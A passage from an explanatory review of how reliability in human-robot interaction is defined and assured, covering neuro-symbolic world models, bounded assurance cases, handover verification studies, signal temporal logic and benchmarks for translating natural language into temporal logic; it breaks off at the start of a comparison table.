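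Choi and colleagues tested NeSyC in four simulated environments. In the *static* setting, the goals and the effects of actions stayed the same. In the *high dynamic* setting, the states of objects, the goals and the preconditions of actions changed unpredictably during a task. They compared NeSyC with CLMASP, which plans with rules written by experts, and with AutoGen, which uses cooperating language-model agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed, first in the static setting and then in the high dynamic one.

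| Environment | CLMASP | AutoGen | NeSyC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 88.5 → 23.8 | 58.5 → 30.9 | 82.9 → 70.7 |
| VirtualHome (household tasks) | 76.4 → 0.0 | 44.3 → 18.9 | 82.3 → 77.5 |
| Minecraft (game world) | 94.4 → 48.9 | 51.1 → 25.6 | 92.2 → 87.8 |
| RLBench (robot arm) | 94.5 → 0.0 | 43.3 → 21.7 | 85.5 → 79.0 |

The expert rules performed best in three of the four static environments but failed badly when the environment no longer matched them. This supports the claim that a robot has to revise its description of the world as it goes along. Performance also depended on the solver. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with plain prompting of the language model for planning, success in the high dynamic version of ALFWorld fell from 70.7% to 17.1%.

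They also tested NeSyC on a real robot tidying a desk that held blocks the robot had no rule for grasping. When the language model only judged whether each action had worked, the robot completed 11.1% of the tasks under changing conditions. This rose to 44.4% when the model also described what had happened, and to 55.6% when a person gave that feedback instead. Corrected examples from a person raised the rate further, to 66.7%, whereas the language model's own corrections lowered it to 33.3%. These rates are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests very few trials, but they fit the view that a person's corrections are useful.

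However, NeSyC's rules are about what the robot can do. The experimenters fixed the goals, and a task counted as complete when the simulated world met them, whether or not a real person would have wanted that outcome. The results provide little evidence of how well a robot can maintain an entry such as wants(person, blue cup).

### Knowledge Module Learning

The other system comes partly from the same research group as the position paper, since Basura Fernando worked on both. *Neuro Symbolic Knowledge Reasoning for Procedural Video Question Answering* (Fernando, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) represents everyday procedures as a graph of 2,954 entities, such as tasks, steps, tools and purposes, with 12,484 relations between them. In Knowledge Module Learning (KML), a small neural network learns each type of relation, such as the one from a step to the tools people use for it.

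To answer a question about a video, a vision model first identifies the step on screen, and a language model writes a short program that chains the modules. If the video shows someone wrapping a pipe band and the question is which tool comes next, the program starts from the current step, finds the next one, and then finds the tool for that step, a wrench.

KML chose the right answer from five options in 78.1% of test questions, compared with 74.2% for the best vision-language model after training on the same graph and sample questions. The gain is modest, but KML also produces a trace that people can read. For a video of someone pouring orange juice into a cup, the trace of likely tools begins with "cup", "mug" and "measuring cup", and then lists "yogurt". A reader can see that yogurt is not a tool and that something went wrong at this point in the chain.

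Kwok and colleagues value such traces because people can verify and debug them. KML does not yet give people what they need at the kitchen table. Fernando and colleagues tested it on instructional videos, without a robot or a partner who could object. Its graph also records only what people generally use a cup for, not what a particular person wants to do with a particular cup.

### The older definition of usability

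Designers have long judged software and other products by how well they work for the people who use them. The 2018 edition of the standard ISO 9241-11 defines *usability* as the extent to which specified users can use a system, product or service to achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Satisfaction depends partly on whether the experience meets their needs and expectations.

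Kwok and colleagues' definition of reliability includes nearly all of this, so a critic could accuse them of renaming usability. Reliability and usability are easy to separate in a pump, which can run for years without a breakdown and still have a confusing control panel. They are harder to separate in a robot that takes spoken requests. If the robot brings someone the wrong cup, the same failure is both a usability problem, because she has not achieved her goal, and a reliability problem, because the robot has not performed as required.

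Unlike the position paper, the standard repeats the word "specified". A tester who follows it writes down who the users are, what they are trying to do and where, before measuring how well they do it. She can therefore keep the focus on the user and still define success before each interaction. Unlike engineers' definitions of reliability, the standard's definition does not require success to last for any length of time.

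### No experiment and no measure

The position paper contains no experiment of its own, so its central claim is a plausible but untested hypothesis. Its evidence comes from studies of the parts, and neither NeSyC nor KML shows that people get what they want more often from a robot with a shared, readable model. A direct test would give the same volunteers the same robot with and without the model, and count how often each volunteer received the cup they had in mind. It is reasonable that Kwok and colleagues proposed a direction and left the test to others, given the bridge's page limit.

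The paper also gives no measure for judging a robot unreliable. If the partners construct reliability as they go, a manufacturer could excuse a robot every time it picked the wrong cup by saying that it and its owner were still building common ground. Without such a measure, buyers could not compare the reliability of two robots, and regulators could not reject either as unreliable.

Researchers can measure common ground, although Kwok and colleagues did not. In *Sharing solutions*, Dillenbourg and Traum used the acknowledgement rate, which is how often partners give each other feedback. *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (2024) describes a method for turning speech, gestures and jointly perceived actions into a running record of what the partners in a task share. Neither quite measures reliability, because a polite person may say "thanks" when she receives the wrong cup. A tester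 could get closer by asking each volunteer to write down which cup she wants before she speaks, then comparing her note with what the robot brings. The tester could then calculate how often the robot fails to meet people's goals.

### Mistaken, conflicting and harmful expectations

People can expect the wrong things of a robot. The person at the table may assume that the robot knows the tea is scalding because she knows it herself. The theory of common ground addresses this problem well, since partners repair mistaken assumptions as well as unclear words. The robot could tell her that it can't sense temperature, and she would then expect less of it. But this only works if one of them notices her mistake before she takes a sip.

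Conflicts between people are harder to handle. In *Towards Robots for Social Engagement*, Cucco, Fisher and colleagues mention a care robot that several patients call at once, and ask how a robot should respond to instructions from different people. An explicit model could record who wants what and show a nurse the conflict, but it would not settle whose request should come first. Whatever the robot did, it would disappoint someone. If reliability is fit with the expectations of everyone involved, such a robot cannot be fully reliable. Kwok and colleagues do not discuss this case.

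A robot can do exactly what a person meant and expected and still cause harm, for example by bringing a patient the second dose of medicine he wants an hour after the first. In a milder case, Cucco and colleagues report that occasional errors can make a humanoid robot seem more human and therefore more likeable, so user satisfaction does not prove that a robot is dependable.

The most convincing reply is to restrict which expectations count. Cucco and colleagues describe an arrangement where regulators set most of a robot's ethical requirements, manufacturers add rules that do not contradict them, and users may then add their own preferences. The patient can then decide which cup his water comes in but not how much medicine he gets. Defenders of the position paper can accept this without giving up their point about the cup, but they would have to admit that some requirements get their authority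 from regulators and manufacturers rather than the people present.

### Errors in the model

An explicit model's accuracy depends on the perception system that supplies its contents. If glare hides the white cup, the model will contain only one cup, the request will look unambiguous, and the robot will deliver the wrong cup even though its logic solver reasoned correctly. KML's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 44.0% when Fernando and colleagues removed the component that recognises the task or step in the video and used raw video features instead.

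They also proved a bound on how errors spread through a chain of modules. The modules pass along lists of numbers, and an error is the distance between the list a module receives or produces and the correct one. Let δ₀ be the error in the initial perception, ε the largest error that each module adds, and L the most by which a module can stretch the distance between two inputs. If ε and L are the same for every module, the error after three of them is at most

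L³δ₀ + ε(L² + L + 1).

With the invented values δ₀ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, the bound at L = 1 is 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, so the perception error may pass through at full size. The bound grows to about 1.25 at L = 1.5 and shrinks to about 0.13 at L = 0.5. A low L reduces the bound, but a module that shrinks every difference also brings the white cup and the blue cup closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart. If perception loses that distinction, careful reasoning afterward cannot restore it.

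Defenders can reply that every robot depends on perception, and that a readable model at least gives someone a chance to catch the error. A program can also keep several interpretations open. KML did best when it used the vision model's five most likely steps, each weighted by its score, and the accuracy of step recognition correlated only moderately (0.24) with the accuracy of the answers. Keeping several interpretations open is in tension with Kwok and colleagues' emphasis on commitment. A sensible compromise would be to keep both interpretations of "the cup" until the robot has to move its arm towards one of them, though the position paper does not specify when that is.

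### What Kwok and colleagues keep of verification

Kwok and colleagues take a "radically different tack" but keep logical reasoning. They praise the logical precision of NeSyC's solver and object only to making reliability depend entirely on verified learned models. With an explicit model, verification engineers could even prove, for example, that the robot never opens its hand unless the model contains the entry gripping(person, cup), although the proof would not show that the entry is true.

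Cucco and colleagues, whose group also verified the Care-O-bot rules, write that a social robot's behaviour must meet people's expectations, and that engineers should validate that the requirements are exactly what the user wants. They describe this as a check on the requirements, whereas Kwok and colleagues expect the robot and its partner to keep settling some of the requirements for as long as they work together.

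## Reliability as a bounded claim kept true over the system's life

A proof about a robot no longer applies when the people around it change their habits. If a robot and its partner work out its requirements during use, a buyer has no requirements to check it against beforehand. Some engineers respond to both problems by claiming less. They state what one robot can currently do, for whom, where and on what evidence, and they narrow or withdraw the claim when something it depends on changes. For the kitchen robot, they might write that with this gripper and software version, it hands ceramic cups to the household's two adults at this table with the lamp on. That claim doesn't cover children, saucepans or later software versions.

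The July 2026 survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* develops this idea in the most detail. It ties every claim to a system configuration, a range of tasks, a robot body, an environment, a body of evidence and an "authority structure", meaning who may start, stop or overrule the robot. A label like "indoor operation" is too broad because it omits factors that change the risk, such as the payload and how close people stand.

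A bounded reliability claim can become invalid without any visible failure. The survey lists retrained software, a recalibrated camera, a new tool and a new user among the possible causes. After a small change, engineers may only need to repeat a few tests, but a different gripper may require them to re-evaluate the whole robot. The bounded view therefore extends the engineering definition of reliability by requiring someone to keep checking whether the "given conditions" still hold.

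### Sustained safe success

The survey calls its goal *sustained safe success*, meaning that the robot reliably completes its intended tasks and risk stays within acceptable bounds for as long as people use it. To measure this, testers sort trials into four outcomes. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Example at the kitchen table | Trials out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | The robot gently hands over the right cup | 80 |
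| Safe failure | It cannot find the cup and gives up without endangering anyone | 9 |
| Unsafe success | It delivers the right cup but swings its arm past her face | 7 |
| Unsafe failure | It drops hot tea in her lap | 4 |

The robot completed the task in 87% of trials, but its *safe-success rate*, the share of trials in which it completed the task without an unacceptable violation, was 80%. A robot that refuses every task would score zero. However, the rate does not distinguish a harmless refusal from a scalding, so the survey recommends also reporting the severity of violations, the worst outcomes and how often people had to step in.

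The formula doesn't specify whether gently delivering the wrong cup counts as a safe success or a safe failure. That depends on the requirement, which testers have to choose before they start counting.

### Testing, proof and monitoring as one process

In June 2026, Zheng and colleagues set out how engineers might gather evidence for such claims and keep it current. They complain that engineers often develop tests, proofs and runtime checks separately, with mismatched assumptions, and they propose an agenda for connecting the three.

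Zheng and colleagues begin with *scenario-based testing*, in which engineers test the robot in situations described in advance, such as two cups at dusk with a person already reaching for one. A language model can turn written requirements into many scenarios, but it may also invent impossible ones, so they would constrain it with explicit rules about objects and physics. To measure how much the tests cover, they prefer to count combinations of objects, positions, interactions and conditions rather than use neuron coverage, which counts how many units of a neural network the tests activate. Neuron coverage is hard to interpret and correlates weakly with finding defects. With three levels of light, one to three cups and four things the person might do, there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. A thousand tests with one cup at noon would cover at most four of them.

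For proofs, Zheng and colleagues consider it computationally intractable to verify a whole robot at once. They propose *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which engineers describe each part by what it guarantees provided that certain assumptions hold. A simplified version for the kitchen robot has three statements:

1. If the lens is clean and the lamp is on, the camera software lists every cup on the table and places each within a centimetre.
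2. If the list is complete, the selection software picks a cup only when exactly one fits the request, and otherwise asks.
3. If the chosen cup is within a centimetre of its listed position, the arm grips it and holds it out below the speed limit.

The engineer checks that the guarantees of the earlier parts supply the assumptions of the later ones. She is then left with two assumptions for the whole robot, the clean lens and the lamp. She can also handle guarantees that occasionally fail. If the three parts break their guarantees with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 even though their assumptions hold, the robot can go wrong only when at least one part does, so

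P(failure) ≤ 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04.

This bound holds even if the failures tend to occur together. The method also suits a robot that changes over time. After replacing the camera, the engineer has to re-examine only the first statement, as long as the new camera software offers the same guarantee.

The parts still have to fit together. If the camera software reports the centre of a cup but the arm is designed to receive the position of its handle, the robot can miss its grip even though both parts work exactly as described. The argument for the bound also depends on the camera being able to see, so the bound no longer applies if glare blinds the camera.

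Zheng and colleagues therefore want monitors that check the assumptions while the robot runs. When an assumption fails, the robot can restrict itself to a smaller working area, switch to a simpler and more cautious controller, or ask for help. They also mention monitoring "requirements of requirements", which means checking whether the robot's own assumptions and safety conditions still apply. A monitor in the kitchen might count how often people let go of a cup early and warn the maker if this happens more often than the proof assumed. The survey recommends giving each monitored condition a threshold, a response, a deadline and someone responsible for resolving it. The deadline matters because a warning about glare is useless if it comes after the robot's hand has opened.

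Finally, engineers should use what they learn at one stage to revise the others. If the monitor records people letting go early, testers can add that scenario to their tests, and the engineer can correct her proof. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reliability is a "continuously evolving assurance process" rather than a one-time certificate.

### What three methods found on one robot

The BERT 2 handover study is a small example of what engineers can learn from such feedback. Webster and colleagues initially found success rates of almost 100% with a formal model, 80% in simulation and 88% with a real robot. They then looked for the causes of the disagreement and found some of them in their own models and checks.

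The simulation used the software framework ROS and the physics simulator Gazebo. At first, the automatic check for a successful handover started only after the sensors had reported that the person was ready, so it would have missed an object that slipped from the robot's hand earlier. The researchers noticed such slips in preliminary runs and rewrote the check to start when the robot grasped the object.

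After the trials with volunteers, the researchers replaced placeholder values in the simulation, such as material properties, with more realistic ones. They made the simulated motion tracker give the wrong position for the object in 3.1% of readings. Because some volunteers had pulled gently, they lowered the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1, a value they found by trial and error.

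The PRISM model took more work. It had four modules for the person, four for the robot and its sensors, and one that kept time. The table shows the calculated success rate after each change.

| Version of the PRISM model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Assumed sensor error rates | 99.9995% |
| Sensor error rates measured in the trials | 99.9995% |
| Only one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
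| 2% chance of losing grip added | 88.2% |
| 0.2% chance of a motion-planning crash added | 88.0% |

Better measurements alone made almost no difference. The model still allowed repeated readings, whereas the researchers had measured how often a sensor failed over an entire handover. Once they allowed only one reading, the calculation became a product of the chances that each part works:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

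The last factor came from the simulation, where the robot's control code crashed in 1 of 500 runs because the motion planner did not respond in time and the code did not handle the delay. At that rate, a test of 100 handovers with volunteers would miss the fault about four times in five. Webster and colleagues could not tell whether the fault also occurs on the physical robot, but they kept it in the model as a precaution.

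They also checked seven other requirements, most of them about safety and timing. For PRISM, the table gives the calculated probability that BERT 2 meets the requirement. For the simulation and the real robot, it gives the number of trials passed out of the number that tested the requirement.

| Requirement | PRISM | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not hand over the object if the person is not ready | 1.0 | 53 of 53 | Never tested |
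| Hands over the object if the person is ready | 0.88 | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Decides within a time limit | 1.0 | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Always releases, refuses or times out | 0.998 | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Does not close its hand when the person is too close | Not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Starts at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Moves its hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never tested | 90 of 90 |

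The perfect simulation score in the second row is misleading. The automatic check counted the person as ready only if the sensors reported it, so it ignored every case in which the sensors missed a gentle pull.

The first row matters most for preventing a dropped cup, but the evidence for it is weak. The volunteers were ready in every trial, so the trials never tested whether the real robot would keep hold of the cup when a person wasn't ready. PRISM's probability of 1.0 depends on the assumption that the sensors never report that a person is ready when they are not. Webster and colleagues set that error rate to zero because they had seen no such errors, although they acknowledged elsewhere that their trials could not be used to estimate it.

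Both the simulation and the tests on the real robot showed that BERT 2 sometimes moved too fast as it reset its position. The study's text reports 78 violations on the real robot, but its results table lists 78 passes and 20 failures. Webster and colleagues recommended a speed limit for resets.

The researchers reconciled the three methods only for the success rate, and only for people who knew the robot and were trying to complete the handover. They suggest claiming only the lowest figure where methods still disagree. In the first round this would have been 80%, which the volunteers' results supported, but only because the simulation happened to overestimate how often the robot lost its grip.

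### What an assurance case contains

To present such mixed evidence without hiding its gaps, many engineers use an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. According to the survey, the main claim should name the versions of the system and its software, the tasks, tools and operating conditions, the people with authority over the robot, the required performance and the criteria for acceptable risk. Smaller claims cover matters such as physical limits, recovery from faults, cybersecurity and monitoring.

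The survey distinguishes four kinds of evidence. Formal evidence depends on the accuracy of a model, and statistical evidence depends on how well the sample represents real use. Empirical evidence from controlled tests covers only the scenarios tested. Operational evidence comes from real use, but a year without recorded harm may mean that people rarely used the robot or did not report problems.

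The main claim for the kitchen robot might be that software version 4.2 with the two-finger gripper may hand cups of cold drinks to the two adults at the table while the lamp is on, and that it brings the intended cup at least 95% of the time. Part of an invented case for it could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason to restrict or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The hand stays below 250 mm/s near a person | Proof about the speed controller, and tests with separate motion tracking | New gripper or controller |
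| The hand opens only while the person is gripping the cup | Model checking, and trials in which people let go early | People let go early more often than the proof assumes |
| The robot brings the intended cup | Trials in which people write down their choice first | More than 1 correction in 20 requests |
| The robot stops when it cannot see properly | Tests with glare and a dirty lens | New camera or lighting |

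The argument also has to show where pieces of evidence depend on each other. The last two claims rely on the same camera, so glare could make the robot choose the wrong cup and also keep it from detecting that its view is poor. Treating the two sets of tests as independent would lead to too much confidence in the result.

### Grading a household robot

The survey proposes six levels, T0 to T5, for rating how strongly the evidence supports a claim about a robot. The examples below apply them to the kitchen.

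| Level | What the maker would have to show |
|---|---|
| T0, no trustworthiness | Nothing; there may be an impressive video, but no supported claim |
| T1, constrained | One largely fixed handover, with hardware limits on speed and force and a person always watching |
| T2, partial | Selected skills, such as gripping and holding out a cup, with monitors for known faults and a person ready to step in |
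| T3, conditional | The whole task from request to delivery within tested limits, with the robot noticing in time when it cannot continue safely |
| T4, high | Several tasks, with the robot handling foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5, sustained | Continued support for the claim as the software, equipment, users or home change |

Suppose the maker has tested the robot on 500 requests for a cup in its own test kitchen, and has added force limits and an emergency stop that the software cannot override. Nothing on the robot detects glare. A vision-language-action model controls the arm, and the maker updates the model's weights each month without repeating the tests.

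The survey judges robots on capability, safety, system design, evidence and governance during use, and a robot's overall level can't exceed its level in the weakest safety-critical area. This robot may fetch cups very well, but its maker has no process for handling changes. It could reach T1 for handing over a cup with someone watching, but it would drop to T0 after the first monthly update because the tests were on the earlier version. It is at T0 from the start for "tidy the kitchen", which nobody tested. For the robot to reach T2, its maker would have to add monitors for glare and other known faults and repeat the relevant tests after each update.

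The levels resemble the ones for self-driving cars, but those classify how much of the driving the car does. A robot that can attempt almost any chore may be at T1, while a well-tested industrial robot with one narrow job may reach T4. The survey leaves the numerical thresholds to standards for each field and does not present its levels as a certification scheme.

### One readable model for proofs and people

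Zheng and colleagues want robots to keep a readable description of objects and relations, similar to the explicit world model that Kwok and colleagues propose. Zheng and colleagues want this because "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalize and individual pixels have no meaning that a specification could use, whereas an engineer can write formulas about an entry such as gripping(person, cup). Kwok and colleagues want such entries so that the robot's partner can understand and correct the robot's model of the world.

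Verification specialists reached a similar conclusion at a seminar in Japan in March 2026. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports that the participants considered full formal verification of realistic learned systems out of reach. They saw symbolic world models as a practical way to separate learned perception, which remains uncertain, from reasoning that engineers can analyse.

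The same description may not suit both purposes equally well. An engineer prefers a fixed vocabulary because a proof covers only the terms in it, but a person may introduce a new term, such as "the good cup". One solution is to prove only properties that hold whichever cup the person wants, such as that the robot never releases any cup unless the person is gripping it. The person can then change the entry for the cup they want without invalidating the proof.

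Zheng and colleagues also want the description to record uncertainty, which is more useful to a program than to a person. A robot could store probabilities of 0.7 for the blue cup and 0.3 for the white one for its monitors to use, but ask the person only, "The blue one?"

### Objections

Zheng and colleagues present an agenda and no working robot, and much of the agenda concerns what future systems could do. In the BERT 2 study, methods did correct one another, but the researchers did the work by hand, for one short task, before anyone relied on the robot. The seminar report by Zheng and colleagues describes a prototype that helps drones choose landing sites. The prototype builds a symbolic model from camera data, uses a language model to write safety rules and lets people refine them. According to the report, which gives no figures, it outperformed purely neural methods. None of these examples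 shows a household robot whose makers kept a reliability claim true through months of updates and changing habits. The individual techniques are credible, but it is still unclear whether people can run them together at a reasonable cost.

A reliability claim is also harder to maintain in a home than in a factory, because a home has no safety engineer. Someone has to read the monitor's warnings, and the maker may need recordings from the kitchen to investigate them. If the maker withdraws the claim overnight, a person who depends on the robot for her meals loses help she had planned on. Restricting the robot to fewer tasks would often be better than switching it off, but the maker would need evidence for the restricted version too.

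A maker could also narrow a claim until it is almost certainly true but nearly useless, such as "hands over one plastic cup at noon." The survey guards against this by requiring adequate capability as well as safety. A buyer can also see how narrow the claim is, but only if she reads the conditions, which people rarely do with household appliances.

The hardest question is who decides what counts as acceptable. Webster and colleagues made their own estimates of the success rates a factory and a laboratory would need, and the same robot met the laboratory's requirement but not the factory's. In the kitchen, one person may accept one wrong cup in ten, while her husband, who can't get up to exchange it, may not. More evidence can show how often the robot errs, but it can't settle their disagreement. Standards and law may set some of the limits, and the maker will set others. Defenders of the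 bounded view can fairly answer that every definition of reliability needs such a decision, and that an assurance case at least puts the decision in writing, so the couple can object to it.

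## Whether what people want can be written as a specification

A reliable robot performs "as required", so all three views depend on someone deciding what the robot should do. People disagree about who should decide, and about whether anyone can write the decision down before the robot and its user have worked together.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who advocate formal methods, found very few formal specifications of good interaction between people and robots. Obvious requirements are often insufficient. For example, if a self-driving car is required only to avoid collisions, the safest way for it to merge onto a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which isn't reasonable on a busy road.

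### Requirements that positions and speeds do not capture

A rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright while helping no more than she needs, because too much help reduces the benefit of the therapy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that too little help also does harm, because frustrated people disengage. An engineer can write "her trunk never tilts by more than 15 degrees" using positions alone. "Do not help more than she needs" is harder to specify because it depends on what she could have done unaided, so the specification needs an estimate of her ability.

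They also want robots that people perceive as safe, which may require a much larger safety margin than avoiding injury does. Researchers usually measure this perception with questionnaires. In the user study for *Intent-Handover* (2025), 30 people rated trust, perceived safety and comfort on seven-point scales, and in some conditions the robot did not account for the risk of its gripper touching their hand. A robot can measure its distance from a hand during a handover but not a questionnaire score, so an engineer has to pick a measurable substitute, such as a minimum distance, and hope that it corresponds to how safe people feel.

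Failures also differ in seriousness. Intruding on someone's personal space is a small social gaffe, whereas dropping an object that a robot and a person are carrying together may damage their interaction for a long time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues would like specifications to rank such failures, so that a robot that can't avoid failing fails in the milder way.

Finally, there is no typical human, so the maker cannot choose one speed or one level of help that is right for everyone. Some people expect an assertive robot and others a meek one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues leave open how much personalization is worth the extra complexity.

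They present all of this as a research programme, and it does not show that specification is impossible. In most of these cases the model lacks a quantity that the requirement refers to, and engineers can sometimes add one. *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions* (Schlossman, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that delivers and collects work, with the aim of making a worker more productive without adding to the stress of a large backlog. The team modelled the worker's workload, wrote the requirements in linear temporal logic and synthesized a controller for a Toyota mobile robot. A formula can refer to a backlog because a backlog can be counted. Validation would still have to check whether the count reflects a particular worker's stress.

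### Signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds distances, speeds and deadlines, which linear temporal logic lacks. As Tumova and colleagues explain, its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators have time intervals. F[0,3] *p* means that *p* holds at some moment in the next three seconds, and G[0,3] *p* means that *p* holds throughout those three seconds.

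Suppose the kitchen robot has to bring a cup within 0.10 m of the person's hand within 3 seconds, without moving its own hand faster than 0.25 m/s. If *d* is the distance from the cup to her hand in metres and *v* is the speed of the robot's hand in metres per second, the requirement is

F[0,3] (0.10 − *d* ≥ 0) ∧ G[0,3] (0.25 − *v* ≥ 0),

where ∧ means "and". Besides a pass or fail, STL gives each run a *robustness score*, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if it violates it. The rules are short:

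- A basic statement scores the value of its left-hand side, here 0.10 − *d* or 0.25 − *v*.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of the two scores.
- F takes the highest score within the interval, and G takes the lowest.

In one run, the cup comes closest to her hand after 2.6 seconds, at 0.07 m, and the robot's top speed is 0.22 m/s. The score is

min(0.10 − 0.07, 0.25 − 0.22) = 0.03,

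so the run passes. Now suppose the robot makes exactly the same movement for a frail user who needs a limit of 0.15 m/s. The score becomes

min(0.10 − 0.07, 0.15 − 0.22) = −0.07,

and the run fails. The verdict depends on the person, as Kwok and colleagues would expect. It is also checkable, since any inspector with the motion recording and the two limits would reach the same two results. A requirement can be relative to a user without being a matter of opinion.

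The first run has margins of 0.03 m for distance and 0.03 m/s for speed, so taking the lower of the two as the score compares metres with metres per second. An engineer could divide each margin by its limit, which gives 0.30 for distance and 0.12 for speed and shows that speed was the tighter constraint. But choosing a scale is a judgement about how much each kind of violation matters. The score also records only the worst moment, so a robot that exceeds the limit for a tenth of a second can score the same as one that exceeds it throughout. It therefore only partly provides the ranking of failures that Kress-Gazit and colleagues want. Tumova and colleagues mention a weighted version of the logic, in which the engineer can give some parts of a formula priority over others.

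Writing the numbers down can also reveal, before the robot is used, that a person's wishes are incompatible. If the robot's hand, holding the cup, starts 0.60 m from the frail user's hand and she keeps still, it has to travel at least 0.50 m. At her speed limit of 0.15 m/s, this takes about 3.3 seconds, which is too long to meet the deadline. She could accept a longer wait, or the robot could start closer to her.

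Tumova and colleagues note that, despite these advantages, STL has a computational drawback. Verification and synthesis are generally undecidable for it, which means that no algorithm can settle every case, while for linear temporal logic they are generally decidable.

### Handovers specified in the logic

Real handovers have more parts than this example. In *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman wrote STL formulas for each phase. A robot giving an object has separate deadlines for picking it up, reaching the handover location, letting go once both partners hold the object, and retreating. A user can also change one formula to choose whether the robot starts reaching before the person does, and whether it goes to a fixed place or follows the person's hand.

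A program generates the robot's motion from the formulas. Every 0.2 seconds in the simulations, it predicts where the person's hand is going and looks for a movement that meets the deadlines. If it finds none, the robot stops. The robot is guaranteed to meet the deadlines as long as the person's behaviour allows it.

Kshirsagar and colleagues then asked which deadlines are realistic. They took recordings of people handing objects to one another and simulated a robot in the receiver's place. The table shows how often the program could find a suitable movement.

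| Robot's top speed | Deadline for reaching the hand | Handovers with a feasible movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 s | 14.3% |
| 1 m/s | 2 s | 91.4% |
| 1 m/s | 3 s | 100% |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 s | 2.9% |
| 0.5 m/s | 3 s | 82.9% |
| 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 97.1% |

Halving the speed limit makes a two-second deadline almost useless. A factory manager could use a table like this to choose a deadline before buying the robot. But a "success" here is only a movement that meets the formula in simulation. The people in the recordings never met the robot, so nobody knows whether they would have liked it.

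Later experiments with a real robot did ask people. In *Timing-Specified Controllers with Feedback for Human-Robot Handovers* (Kshirsagar, Ravi and colleagues, 2022), participants received mock vaccine vials, and each handover had to take a permitted time, such as one to four seconds. They had five minutes to set the robot's timing themselves, and then did 18 handovers. The researchers tested two controllers that accept a maximum reaching time and warn the user when they can't meet it. One moves the robot's hand as smoothly as possible, while the other keeps it as close to the person's hand as possible and also lets the user set a delay before it starts. A separate group of participants compared each controller with a standard one that has a single speed setting, and each group's data came from 30 people.

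The smooth controller averaged 2.77 failures in the first round of 18 handovers, compared with 1.87 for the standard one. In the other experiment, the controller that stayed close to the person's hand averaged 1.93, compared with 2.97 for the standard one, and people rated it as more dependable. Both new controllers accepted a deadline in seconds, which most of the participants who commented on clarity found easier to understand than a speed setting. The deadline did not specify how the robot should move in the meantime, and this seems to have mattered a great deal. One participant liked that the robot "basically put the tubes into my hand", a preference they could hardly have stated before trying it. The wording of the warnings also changed between the two experiments, so the motion may not explain the whole difference.

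People were not especially good at setting their own requirements either. When they had to finish quickly, 13 of the 30 users of the better controller added a delay for the green vials, although the best delay was zero. Users also rated that controller as more efficient to work with, even though the rounds took longer. A designer who wants to give people what they want has to decide whether to prioritize how long a round takes or how fast it feels.

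Engineers have used STL to specify comfort as well as timing. *Ergonomic Collaboration between Humans and Robots* describes a planner for a drone that hands objects to people working on power lines. The planner lets users specify behaviour that prioritises ergonomics and their own preferences.

### Translating requests into formulas

Few people at a kitchen table would write any of these formulas. They would say what they want, and a program would have to translate it. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) explains that existing benchmarks for this translation measured only whether a program got the logic right. The near-perfect scores it reports on those benchmarks made the problem look nearly solved until recently, but the benchmarks ignored *grounding*, which here means connecting the terms in a formula to things in a new environment. A program could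 correctly translate "never touch the glass" into G ¬touch(glass) without knowing which object on the table is the glass.

Language models scored lower on harder tests. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), described each in four English versions, and tested how well five language models could translate the English into LTL. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 67.7% without examples. It scored 48.4% on instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the English sentence made little consistent difference.

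The steps after translation were far less prone to error. The software found a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated requirements it could handle, and all of those controllers satisfied their formulas.

A formula with the wrong meaning usually still looks normal. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its translations had the intended meaning. The general language models in the comparison did worse, though all were from 2024 or earlier. A model checker would accept most of the wrong formulas and prove results about them.

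These tests may be harder than everyday use. Bayat and colleagues generated their formulas at random, with up to nine nested temporal operators, and people rarely give instructions like that. They also rewrote 29.3% of the machine-written English paraphrases by hand after checking those that no model had translated correctly. The rewrites raised the average score by about 10 percentage points, so some of the apparent failure came from flawed test questions.

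Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, obtained better results by restricting the translator's possible outputs. Their main version answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions instead of generating a formula word by word. For "visit street 5 but never enter parking lot 2", the questions are whether the instruction contains a place to visit, whether it contains one to avoid, and which places these are. A simple program then assembles the formula F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. For complicated nested formulas, another version picks one symbol at a time. Both run on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer. The table compares their accuracy with that of two large cloud models.

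| Test | Translator on the robot | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
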